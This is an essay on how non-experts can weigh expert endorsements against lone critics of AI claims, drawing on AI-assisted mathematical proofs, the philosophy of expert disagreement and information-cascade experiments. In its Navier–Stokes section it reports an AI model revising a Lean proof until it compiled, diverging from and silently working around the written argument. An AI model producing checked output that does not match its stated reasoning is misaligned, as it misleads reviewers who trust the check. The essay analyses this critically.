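Another manuscript claiming to prove the hypothesis came out on the same day, and readers had to judge it by reading it. Alessandro Masullo had spent twelve years writing the 940-page draft without AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, released it in a blog post, *Hurried Announcement* (2026), and wrote that it was "so far looking good".

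Vakil was relying on Brian Conrad, saying he had "great faith in Brian's judgement". Conrad had been reading the draft for months and had supervised Masullo as a graduate student. A reader who saw two eminent professors on Masullo's side therefore had only his former supervisor's judgement to go on. Calegari thought the post was a bad idea because it implicitly lent the draft the authority of Vakil's office.

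About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Leo Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The mathematician John Baez said that a key calculation might be wrong and that another inference did not hold, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社, *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？*, 2026). Masullo said that he had known there were many errors and had planned to spend another year on revisions. Conrad said the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

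Several people sent Calegari AI-assisted objections to the draft, but he did not take them seriously at first sight because ChatGPT "often makes serious objections to easily fixable errors". He doubted the draft because he had heard rumours of similarly grand claims from Masullo since about 2017. This is a judgment about a person, and Calegari stressed that he had never met Masullo and could be wrong.

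One fault required no such judgment. The Taiwanese reporter 羅 (2026) noted in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* that Chapter 13, where Masullo should have derived the conclusion, held only a placeholder. A non-expert could not say whether Masullo's strategy might eventually work, but could see without any mathematics that a proof missing its final step is unfinished, regardless of Vakil's office or Conrad's months of reading.

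### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

A critic can also be right about an error while the main claim survives. In September, OpenAI released a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, in a written paper with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two contain different arguments.

One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. In an estimate involving pressure, the written bound depends on a single measure of how far two flows differ, while the Lean bound also involves a second measure. OpenAI's model reached the Lean bound by a different chain of inequalities.

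The mismatches arise because the AI system keeps revising its Lean proof, using the written one as a guide, until Lean accepts it. The system doesn't have to follow the written steps, and working around a wrong one helps it reach a proof that compiles. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the faulty factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for a Lean version, it found the correct roots and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

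Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they explicitly take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They argue that Lean does not guarantee the written proof, which needs ordinary peer review.

A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The written m + 4 estimate looks sound. The argument starts with four spare derivatives and loses one to a division, which leaves a sum over a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, which is fast enough for the sum to converge. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs.

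Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. But they show with two worked examples that translation went wrong in a very prominent case, and they expect more such cases.

The headline "OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match its computer check" would be accurate, and most readers would take it to mean that the result is in doubt. The Riemann proof isn't open to this criticism because, as Torres points out, it has no written version that could differ from the code.

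### Wrong refutations are cheap

The main objection to following critics who show errors is that anyone can allege an error, and answering the allegation takes far more work than making it. Language models have made this worse. Calegari had received several AI-written critiques of Masullo's draft within three days. Many people had also spread a false "debunking" of the Riemann proof, which the journalist Jesse Singal (2026) wrote about on 1 December in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. A non-expert who followed everyone who claimed to have found a mistake would have rejected a correct proof.

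The usual reply is that experts should check specific objections first. Suppose a vague objection takes ten hours to answer and is right one time in a hundred, while a specific one takes fifteen minutes and is right one time in twenty. An expert would then spend 1,000 hours on vague objections for every real error found, and five hours on specific ones. Critics who want an answer can make their objections easy to test. Someone who thinks the Riemann proof is wrong should be able to say which of Buzzard's questions has the answer "no", so that others can check it.

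How easily a claim can be checked also affects how a non-expert should interpret silence. A sweeping critique probably goes unanswered because nobody has a week to spend on it. But silence strengthens the critic's case when the claim would take ten minutes to test, since the company may prefer not to answer.

The reply has become weaker, though, because detail is no longer a good sign of effort. A critic who cited a page and an equation had probably read them, but a chatbot can now supply both within minutes, and it is sometimes right. GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to describe the m + 4 mismatch after Bastounis and colleagues told it where to look, but they still had to check both proofs by hand, which they called "delicate and highly time consuming". So an objection deserves priority if other people can test it easily, and detail alone doesn't make it easy to test. The drawback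 of this rule is that a good objection has to wait if nobody can test it quickly.

### Why most AI claims lack such a check

Even for the Riemann result, Lean can check the proof but not how much of the work was Claude's. Two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he thought that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea.

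Most claims about AI are like the disputed part. Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement matches the words, has no good answer for a claim such as "this model can do a junior programmer's job", because nobody wrote down an agreed meaning in advance. A company and its critic can test different versions of the claim and both report their results honestly. Outsiders often cannot repeat the test, because only the company has the model and it may have changed the model since.

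The results are also usually rates. If a company reports that its model completes 80% of certain tasks, a critic who posts one spectacular failure hasn't contradicted the company. Safety claims are even harder to check, because they concern what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. A single disaster would refute a promise that none will ever happen, but companies rarely promise that.

The easiest broad claims to refute are those of the form "AI cannot do this", because a single verified example, such as the unit distance disproof, is enough. A critic who says that a company's test exaggerates what its model can do may be as right as Bloom was but have nothing that a stranger could look up or run. Many disputes over benchmarks and demonstrations are like this, and in them a non-expert has to weigh one expert's word against another's.

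## The case for not choosing between experts

Some philosophers think it is a mistake for non-experts to try to work out whether a company or its critic is more trustworthy, even when nobody outside the company can check the critic's point. They argue that choosing the right expert takes nearly as much knowledge as answering the question.

### Levy's argument

A non-expert can decide between experts who disagree by judging the disputed question or by judging the experts. Almost everybody gives up on judging the question, because it would require much of the experts' training. Goldman and his successors recommended judging the experts, and listed signs of a reliable one, such as credentials, a good track record and the agreement of other experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that judging the experts ends up requiring the non-expert to judge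 the question too.

He grants that these are the right signs and that people who use them often gain knowledge. But in a serious dispute both sides can usually display them, and it takes expertise to tell whose signs to trust.

Agreement among experts counts for little if they copied one another, but scientists have to rely on one another constantly. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. To tell sensible reliance from herding, an outsider would have to know how much reliance is normal in that field, which can differ even between branches of one discipline. Someone who reads that most AI researchers accept a claim therefore can't tell from their agreement whether they had good reasons for it.

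Track records raise a similar problem. If a car's new brake pads work, the owner learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. Sometimes even experts can't tell whether a prediction was right years later, so a novice can hardly grade the forecasters. For example, researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, yet there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

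Levy next borrows an idea from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who says that experts commit *epistemic trespassing* when they pass judgment on a question in someone else's field. A virologist does this if she announces, from her own reading of the evidence, that lockdowns do more good than harm. Trespassers are usually much less reliable than experts in the field, so anyone who learns that an opinion was formed this way has a reason to discount it. Levy thinks that a novice who picks a side in a lasting dispute is doing the same thing with less training, so the novice's choice should be discounted at least as much.

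He argues that the signs only help people extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor, while someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its fellows. Both have checked credentials, and checking more carefully wouldn't change either one's mind. His advice to novices is to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful.

The argument is most convincing for old disputes, and his main example is climate change. He writes of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". Disputes that the signs can settle end quickly, so the ones that last are those where the signs have failed. But most non-experts meet an AI claim when it is a few days old, before anyone has sorted the easy cases from the hard ones. Masullo's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because it had no final chapter,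 even though two eminent mathematicians backed it.

His comparison with trespassing also proves less than it seems to. He notes that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because a novice can build on whatever both sides accept. A novice's choice may be unreliable but still slightly better than a coin toss.

### Suspending judgment

Unlike Levy, the philosopher Michael Huemer tells novices to suspend judgment. As Worsnip summarises his reasoning in *Deference to Experts*, if the experts have not reached a consensus, the question is probably very hard to answer on the current evidence, and a non-expert who expects to succeed where the experts have collectively failed is being presumptuous.

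The bioethicist Jamie Watson reaches the same conclusion in a dispute about vaccines. In September 2021 the committee that advises the UK government on vaccination, the JCVI, declined to recommend Covid vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. The committee was uncertain how often the vaccines caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did recommend them. A few days after the JCVI's decision, the UK government authorised the vaccines anyway, partly to keep children in school.

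Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, argue from this case that experts on matters of public interest have authority only if the public trusts them. They think that two groups with similar credentials and records may "cancel each other out", and that Goldman's signs would hardly help a parent choose between them. They set that problem aside and want experts to earn trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and the value judgments behind their advice.

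Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public's trust has no bearing on who is right. If the CDC had been humble, honest and transparent, and the JCVI had been none of these, that would not have made the CDC right about the vaccine. Openness may not even win trust. When emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for misconduct. In Watson's view, everyone, including paediatricians, should suspend judgment while the experts disagree about the facts. The experts keep their general authority in the meantime, so a parent shouldn't ask an anti-vaccine group to break the tie.

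Suspending judgment means returning to the probability one held before hearing the experts. If two experts are each right 75% of the time and they disagree, their likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3, which multiply to 1. A non-expert who thought a claim 20% likely beforehand should still think it 20% likely, not 50%.

Watson applies the rule only to disagreements about facts. The JCVI weighed medical risks against medical benefits, whereas the government also considered schooling, so they weren't contradicting each other. Some disagreements about values look factual. Watson cites a study of soil toxicologists who had trained at many of the same institutes but set different safety limits. The Americans wanted proof that soil was harmful before regulating it, while the Europeans wanted proof that it was safe. A company and its critic can likewise accept the same test results and disagree about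 who has to prove what. Non-experts don't have to suspend judgment on that question, because technical training doesn't settle it.

The rule's implications for a lone critic are less clear. Huemer and Watson both have in mind a field without a settled opinion, and Watson doesn't say how many dissenters it takes to unsettle a field. If one dissenter were enough, non-experts would have to suspend judgment about nearly everything, because a large audience almost always includes somebody who objects. The rule would also be easy to exploit. The tobacco industry spent heavily on research, partly to cultivate friendly experts. An AI company that wanted the public to ignore a well-supported safety warning would only have to find one qualified person to dispute it. So a defender of this view has to distinguish one dissenter from a divided field, which requires some way of counting experts.

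Watson was more hopeful about non-experts in 2020. *The Small but Unsettling Voice of the Expert Skeptic* is about people who doubt experts in general, such as those who thought officials were inflating the Covid death toll, not experts who dissent. Most non-experts, he wrote, "do okay" at deciding whom to trust, and can look up a lawyer's credentials or ask friends who have used her. They struggle when a question is new, urgent, politicised or bound up with their own interests. A claim about AI is often all of these. He still suggested strategies, including looking for "meta-expert consensus", which is agreement among different kinds of experts with no conflict of interest. By 2025 he had concluded that no list of signs would protect the public, because people can manipulate any sign.

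### Preemption and conflicting authorities

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives one of the strictest accounts of how to treat a trusted expert. Her *preemption* thesis holds that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against believing it, not be added to them. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who applied it to political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late.

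In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski argues that to treat someone as an authority, a person must conscientiously judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. The main argument for preemption, or letting the authority's belief replace one's own reasons, is about track records. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to pick green on about 75% of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Likewise, anyone who sometimes overrules a better judge will lose accuracy.

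Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that a person could do better than always following the authority by making an exception when she knows the authority is wrong. Preemption also goes wrong when the non-expert has evidence that the authority lacks. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet when he was a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. The instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons. A translator who sees a model misread contracts every week may also know something that the people praising the model don't.

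Lackey's objection about conflicting authorities matters more here. If each authority's word replaces every other reason, a non-expert cannot weigh two authorities against each other when they disagree. Believing both would be contradictory. Believing neither seems wrong if one has much better support, but choosing that one means weighing evidence, which preemption rules out. Zagzebski writes, "I do not offer a formula for resolving disagreement". She thinks people must work out whom they trust most on reflection, but that doesn't help someone who has no basis for ranking the authorities.

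Thomas Grundmann, who also defends preemption, gives a partial answer in *Preemptive Authority*. Grundmann argues that an expert's word replaces only the non-expert's reasons about the subject itself. The non-expert may still reject an individual expert on "social evidence", meaning how many other experts agree or disagree. A preemptionist can therefore dismiss a lone critic whom most colleagues reject. But this repeats the case for siding with the majority, and it fails in the same way if the colleagues copied one another.

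Lackey would drop preemption and treat experts as advisers, much as jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and then weigh all the evidence. Even a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains the matter better and listens to questions. But those skills are weak evidence of being right. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to come across better than genuine experts who debate poorly. Courts help jurors by limiting who may testify and letting lawyers cross-examine witnesses, but people reading about an AI dispute usually have no such help.

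### Better institutions

Levy thinks philosophers should stop writing advice for novices and help build institutions that novices can rely on. As societies grew and people moved around more, buyers often didn't know the seller, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules gradually replaced personal reputation. He wants equivalents for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits this will be difficult to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, likewise shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions.

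Watson's model is a hospital team. Nobody at a care-planning meeting checks everyone else's credentials, because the hospital has already done so and has procedures for catching mistakes. Watson suggests that non-experts outside such institutions get to know experts in neighbouring fields. A shopkeeper with a programmer friend could ask her whether a critic's complaint about a coding test is serious. She may not know the answer, but she is better placed than he is to judge the people arguing. Watson thinks a shopkeeper without such a friend may have to suspend judgment.

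Mathematics already has some of this in Mathlib, which contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge announced his proof. An AI company and its critics could similarly agree on a test before the next model exists, though that won't help someone who has to decide about the current model now.

### Acting before the experts agree

In September 2021 parents could suspend judgment about the vaccine, but they still had to either vaccinate their children or leave them unvaccinated. Zagzebski credits Arnon Keren with the underlying distinction, which is that someone who owns shares can only sell or keep them, while someone considering a claim can believe it, disbelieve it or do neither. Levy concedes that people often have to choose between experts, and that their lives may depend on the choice.

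Defenders of suspending judgment can reply that people can often decide what to do without deciding which expert is right. For example, a clinic might be considering an AI system that writes up consultations. The vendor says it is safe, and one researcher says it sometimes invents drug allergies. The manager estimates that using the system would gain the clinic £10,000 if the vendor is right and cost it £90,000 if the researcher is right. Using it is worthwhile only if the researcher has less than a 10% chance of being right. A manager who can only place that chance between 20% and 80% already knows enough to decline, or to pay for a small trial first.

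The reply fails when the possible gain and loss are equal. If both are £50,000, the right decision depends on whether the researcher's chance of being right is above or below 50%, and a manager who has suspended judgment cannot tell which it is. Even a weak ability to choose between experts helps in this case. Suppose the vendor and the researcher are equally likely to be right, and a manager can pick the right one 55% of the time. She gains £5,000 on average each time she uses a system, while a manager who tosses a coin gains nothing on average.

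When governments wait for experts to agree, they favour whoever benefits from the delay. Criminal courts avoid this problem by deciding in advance who must prove the case, so jurors who remain unsure can still return a verdict. A regulator could likewise decide in advance whether a company must show that its AI model is safe or a critic must show that it is dangerous.

### Three questions of fact

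The arguments for siding with the majority, siding with the critic and suspending judgment rest on different assumptions about three factual questions.

How much weight a lone critic deserves depends partly on whether the people who endorse an AI claim judged it independently. A critic whom eight independent judgments would outweigh can still outweigh a single judgment that eight people repeat. Levy thinks novices cannot tell these situations apart. If he is right, they need evidence about how opinions on AI usually spread.

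The case for not choosing also depends on whether non-experts can recognise a reliable critic. If they do no better than chance, the argument for suspending judgment is strong whenever nobody can check the critic's point. Siding with the majority would also be hard to defend, since non-experts would still have to decide whose opinions to count.

The last is how often lone critics of AI claims have been right. A non-expert can use such a rate without following anyone's argument. Suppose critics who pointed to a specific error had been right nine times in ten, and those who predicted that AI would fail at something only once in ten. A non-expert could then believe the first kind and doubt the second. Levy would object that experts also dispute who was right in the past, but that is harder to dispute when a later model has publicly done what the critic said it couldn't.

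## How copied opinions form cascades and what one dissenter changes

Ten people who endorse a claim one after another may have made ten separate judgments or only two, depending on how much each relied on earlier endorsements. Relying on them is usually sensible, but it can lead careful people to agree on a wrong answer that their combined evidence would have ruled out. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens.

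### Why two matching choices are enough

In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. The same mathematics covers people who decide in turn whether a claim is true. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person privately gets one piece of evidence, or signal, that is right two times in three. The errors are independent of one another. People see what those ahead of them chose but not why, and everyone's only aim is to be right.

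Ann goes first and follows her signal. If she chooses "true", Bob can infer that her signal favoured "true". If his own signal also favours "true", he agrees with her. If it favours "false", the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees two people who chose "true". She knows what Ann's signal was, but Bob may have tossed a coin. If the claim is true, Ann had a 2/3 chance of choosing "true", and Bob then had a 5/6 chance of agreeing (2/3 for a matching signal, plus half of the remaining 1/3), so the chance of both choices is 5/9. If the claim is false, the chances are 1/3 and 2/3, which gives 2/9. The two choices are 2.5 times as probable if the claim is true. Carol's own signal changes the odds by only a factor of 2, so even if it favours "false", the odds are still 1.25 to 1 that the claim is true, and she chooses "true" whatever her signal is.

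Dan knows all this, so he learns nothing from Carol's choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him. This is the information cascade mentioned earlier. Even if ten thousand more people choose "true", the evidence will still favour the claim by only 2.5 to 1, which is a 71% chance that it is true.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel out and Carol chooses as if she were first. This happens only 2/9 of the time, so 78% of queues are in a cascade after two people. After ten people, only about one queue in 1,800 has not entered a cascade.

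Each pair that starts afresh has a 5/9 chance of both choosing correctly and a 2/9 chance of both choosing wrongly. Right cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, so a long queue is right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for one person alone. If eleven of the same people had voted in secret instead, the majority would have been right 88% of the time. With 101 people, that rises to more than 99.9%.

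The queue wastes this information because a yes or no doesn't show how strong someone's evidence was. If Carol had to give a probability, she would say 56% after a contrary signal and 83% after a supporting one, so Dan could tell which she had received. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research, explain that cascades form when people can only accept or refuse, but generally not when their choices respond even slightly to their private evidence. The survey's examples include patients who turned down good transplant kidneys because patients ahead of them on the waiting list had refused them.

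Stubborn people make the group more likely to settle on the right answer. If Bob always follows his own signal when he is torn, two matching choices mean two matching signals. The odds that those choices are right rise to 4 to 1, and the group locks into the wrong answer one time in five instead of two in seven. The survey makes the same point about a person who overrates her own evidence, since her choice then reveals what that evidence was.

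A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the whole group less accurate. Suppose Ann is right 68% of the time instead of 67%, and everybody knows it. Bob now sides with her even when his signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The whole queue is then right 68% of the time, compared with 71% if Ann had been no better than the rest. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which the survey explains as a way to limit senior judges' influence. AI announcements usually follow the opposite order, with the company and its best-known researchers speaking first.

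### What one dissenter does to a cascade

A cascade with a million followers is no stronger than one with two, so it doesn't take much to end it. Suppose a thousand people have chosen "true" and the next person is Eve, who everyone knows is right 80% of the time. Her signal favours "false" by 4 to 1, which outweighs the crowd's 2.5 to 1 for "true", so she dissents. The chance that the claim is true falls from 71% to 38%. That is close enough to even odds for the next ordinary person to follow his own signal, so people behind him can learn something from his choice again.

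Eve would have dissented only if she was right more often than the crowd, which is right five times in seven. If she is right more than five times in six, her dissent starts a new cascade instead of only reopening the question. Her choice then outweighs the crowd's evidence and the next person's signal combined, so everyone after her copies her. If she is right 90% of the time, the claim still has a 22% chance of being true, and if it is, nobody after her would find out.

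In this model, someone who is no better informed than the crowd follows it, and her doubts never reach anyone. She can break the cascade if she publishes her evidence instead of her conclusion. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public signal can break a long cascade even if it is weaker than one person's private signal. With the numbers used here, a public test that is right only 56% of the time is enough to make the next person use his own evidence.

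Suppose someone publishes a test that is right 60% of the time, and it contradicts the crowd. People go back to using their own signals until a new cascade forms. The queue then switches to the right answer four times in seven if the crowd was wrong, and to the wrong answer one time in seven if the crowd was right. One such test, whichever way it comes out, raises the queue's accuracy from 71% to 77%. The 1992 paper gives a similar calculation for a queue of 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. The queue ends up right 81% of the time without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with an average of ten.

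This is the best argument for the earlier advice that modest experts should publish their own reading of the evidence, even if they privately defer to others. An expert who thinks "my test went badly, but everyone else seems convinced, so it's probably fine" may be right about the claim, but she withholds her test result, which the others don't have.

An ill-informed dissenter can reverse a cascade just as Eve did if people overrate him, because the people behind him respond to how reliable they think he is. Suppose everybody takes a famous critic to be right 90% of the time, but on this question he is guessing. If he dissents, everyone behind him follows. The crowd had a 71% chance of being right, and his guess contains no information, so the new consensus is right only 29% of the time. To an outsider, this looks the same as when Eve was right 90% of the time. A rush to the critic's side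 is therefore no better as evidence than the earlier rush to endorse the claim, unless some of the people who switched looked at the evidence again.

The people who abandoned the Erdős claim in October 2025 had better grounds than that, because they could look up the papers that Thomas Bloom's objection relied on.

### Urns and lines

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997 with two urns, one holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other holding one *a* and two *b*. A single draw therefore indicated the correct urn two times in three. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six students in turn each drew a ball privately, put it back, and guessed the urn aloud to the group, earning $2 for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible, and in some of them the group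 settled on the wrong urn.

Students might have joined these cascades without reasoning as Carol does. In the basic version of the experiment, someone who only counts the earlier guesses usually makes the same choice as someone who calculates the odds. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran an experiment to distinguish counting from calculating, and found little evidence that people were calculating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

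This is mildly good news for anyone who relies on a crowd, since people who trust their own evidence too much leave more information for others. It also fits some later experiments. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The marginal majority effect* that wrong majorities tended to correct themselves in experiments where the cascade model predicted they would last.

People may also go along with a group for reasons unrelated to evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On their own, they made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch then put each student in a group whose other members were secretly working for him and had agreed to give the same wrong answer on most rounds. The students gave the wrong answer in about 37% of those rounds.

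When Asch had one other person in the group give the correct answer, the student made about a quarter as many mistakes as when the rest of the group was unanimous. Mistakes also fell sharply, to 9%, when the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's. So even a dissenter who was wrong could free the student from the group by showing that disagreement was possible.

Asch's students could see the lines for themselves, and most of those who went along with the group knew or suspected that it was wrong. A researcher who has tried a model and privately found it disappointing is in a similar position. One public critic, even a mistaken one, may lead her to say what she found. A commentator who has only read the press release has no findings of his own to reveal, so his change of mind after a critic speaks up gives a non-expert very little evidence. People who follow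 the first dissenter add much evidence only if they bring observations of their own.

### When seeing other people's answers hurts

Urn experiments give everyone a signal of known quality, but in life some people find a question easy and others find it baffling. Frey and van de Rijt used such questions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, including which of two shapes was larger and whether Napoleon went to Elba or Saint Helena in 1814. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions, one person after another. In one condition people could see how many earlier members had chosen each answer, and in the other they could not.

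On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered without seeing earlier answers, and in 160 of 200 when they could see them. The independent groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the eighth. But individuals were right more often when they could see earlier answers.

In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier use an example of three groups of three people to show how social influence can make more individuals right but fewer majorities right. When everyone answers alone, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine people and all three majorities are right. If people can see earlier answers, the two groups in which someone right speaks first become unanimous. In the third group, the mistaken person speaks first and one of the other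 two follows. Seven of the nine people are now right, but only two of the three majorities are. The extra right answers went to groups whose majorities were already right, which Yang and Grenier compare to gerrymandering.

The majority's accuracy is usually the right measure for non-experts, because the majority's verdict is what reaches them. An expert who copies other experts may well improve her own answer while making the consensus less reliable for outsiders.

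Frey and van de Rijt then moved online, with groups of up to 100 people. On easy questions, early mistakes disappeared as more people answered. On difficult ones, a group that started wrong stayed wrong, even with 100 people. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a report from van de Rijt's university, EUI, quotes him comparing his subjects to the jurors in *12 Angry Men*, who go along with a hasty verdict until one of them objects.

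Gelastopoulos and colleagues give a condition for when a worse answer can keep its lead. A wrong answer can lock in if the gain from moving from slightly behind to slightly ahead, which they call the marginal majority effect, is larger than the right answer's advantage when both are equally popular. Suppose 45% of people pick the wrong answer when the two are equally popular, giving the right answer a 10-point advantage. If moving from slightly behind to slightly ahead adds 16 points to an answer's share of newcomers, half of that gain lies above the level point, so a wrong answer with a narrow lead attracts 53% of newcomers. That is more than half, so its lead can last. If the gain is only 6 points, it attracts 48% and its lead shrinks. In their reanalysis of three earlier experiments, this condition predicted most of the cases in which a worse option locked in.

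A wrong consensus is most likely to last when the evidence is nearly balanced and people are eager to be on the winning side. If anyone who checks a claim can see that it is false, majority support for it should erode even without an unusually brave critic, as long as people keep checking.

Copying can help the majority on questions that most people get wrong alone. In Frey and van de Rijt's groups of 100, the majority was right on 9% of such questions when people answered separately and on 30% when they could see earlier answers. In their online groups of 15, seeing earlier answers made no clear difference. A group that would nearly always be wrong has its best chance when the first few people happen to answer correctly and others copy them. Copying may therefore do less harm where experts share a mistaken assumption, but a non-expert can rarely tell when they do.

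Copying also affects numerical estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. People could revise their answers several times, and some saw either the average or all of the other estimates before doing so. Seeing other people's estimates brought the answers closer together without making their average more accurate, and it made people more confident. An outsider who saw the final estimates would have been misled by both the agreement and the confidence.

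False praise seems to spread more easily than false criticism. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers added fake votes at random to comments on a website where users rate one another's contributions. A fake positive vote made the next rating 32% more likely to be positive and raised final ratings by 25% on average, whereas users corrected fake negative votes. The effect varied by topic, and praising a website comment is very different from praising an AI system. But if something similar happens with technical claims, an unearned early endorsement will do more lasting damage than an unearned early objection.

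### When it helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the opposite of what Lorenz and colleagues had found. They also asked people for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a plate of food, and randomly assigned them to answer alone or in one of two kinds of network. In the decentralised network, everyone could see the answers of the same number of people. In the centralised network, everyone else could see the answers of one central person.

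The decentralised groups became more accurate as their members revised their estimates, even though those estimates also became more alike. People with good first estimates tended to change them less than people with poor ones, so the group moved towards the better answers. In the centralised groups, everyone moved towards the estimate of the person in the middle, and the group's estimate tended to get worse.

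Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that people's estimates improved by about the same amount whether they saw every other answer or only the average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how the estimates are spread before anyone talks, as well as on the shape of the network. If most people start out too low and one influential person is closer to the truth, a centralised network can be better.

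Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. In the experiments where social influence helped, people usually answered before seeing anyone else's answer. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, they did not. Yang and Grenier put both procedures into one mathematical model and found that, on questions most people get right alone, moderate influence makes majorities more accurate if everyone answers first and then revises together, but less accurate if people answer one after another. When people answer in turn, a wrong first answer can mislead everyone who follows, whereas a group that answers simultaneously goes wrong only if many of its members start out wrong. Very strong influence is harmful under either procedure.

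They also reanalysed four experiments, using questions that between 40% and 60% of people answered correctly alone. In three of them, the groups whose members could see one another's answers split into two clusters, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. The fourth experiment, in which everyone answered first and then had only two rounds to revise, did not show this split. Where groups do split this way, the same group answering the same question twice may firmly agree on one answer the first time and the opposite answer the second.

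Social media discussion of a new AI model resembles the harmful cases more than the helpful ones. People comment in turn, the question is often a crude one such as whether the breakthrough is real, and a few accounts with enormous followings act as the person in the middle. The helpful cases are more like a forecasting exercise in which everyone submits a probability before seeing the others', or peer review in which referees write their reports without seeing one another's.

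### An illustration with ten commentators

In this invented example, a company announces that its new model finds security flaws in software as reliably as a professional tester. Ten commentators try the model for an afternoon, which gives each one evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They post their verdicts one at a time, each after reading the earlier ones, and all ten endorse the claim. A non-expert starts at even odds that the claim is true.

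If the non-expert treats the ten verdicts as independent, each one doubles the odds in favor of the claim, bringing them to 1,024 to 1. Suppose a critic then publishes a rejection of the claim based on a month of careful testing, a method that is right 80% of the time. The odds fall only to 256 to 1, so the critic seems hardly worth reading. The same kind of calculation earlier gave eight independent endorsers a 47-to-1 advantage over a critic.

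If the verdicts formed a cascade, the ten endorsements favored the claim by 2.5 to 1, and after the critic's report the claim has a 38% chance of being true. The non-expert can't see whether the verdicts were copied or independent, but unanimity is some evidence of copying, as it was with the eight endorsers. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should treat the ten endorsements as favoring the claim by about 2.6 to 1, barely more than if copying were certain.

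The weight of the endorsements then depends on the first two commentators. If the company gave them early access because they had liked its previous models, and they would have endorsed this one whether or not the claim was true, the odds from all ten endorsements are 1 to 1. After the critic's report, the claim then has a 20% chance of being true.

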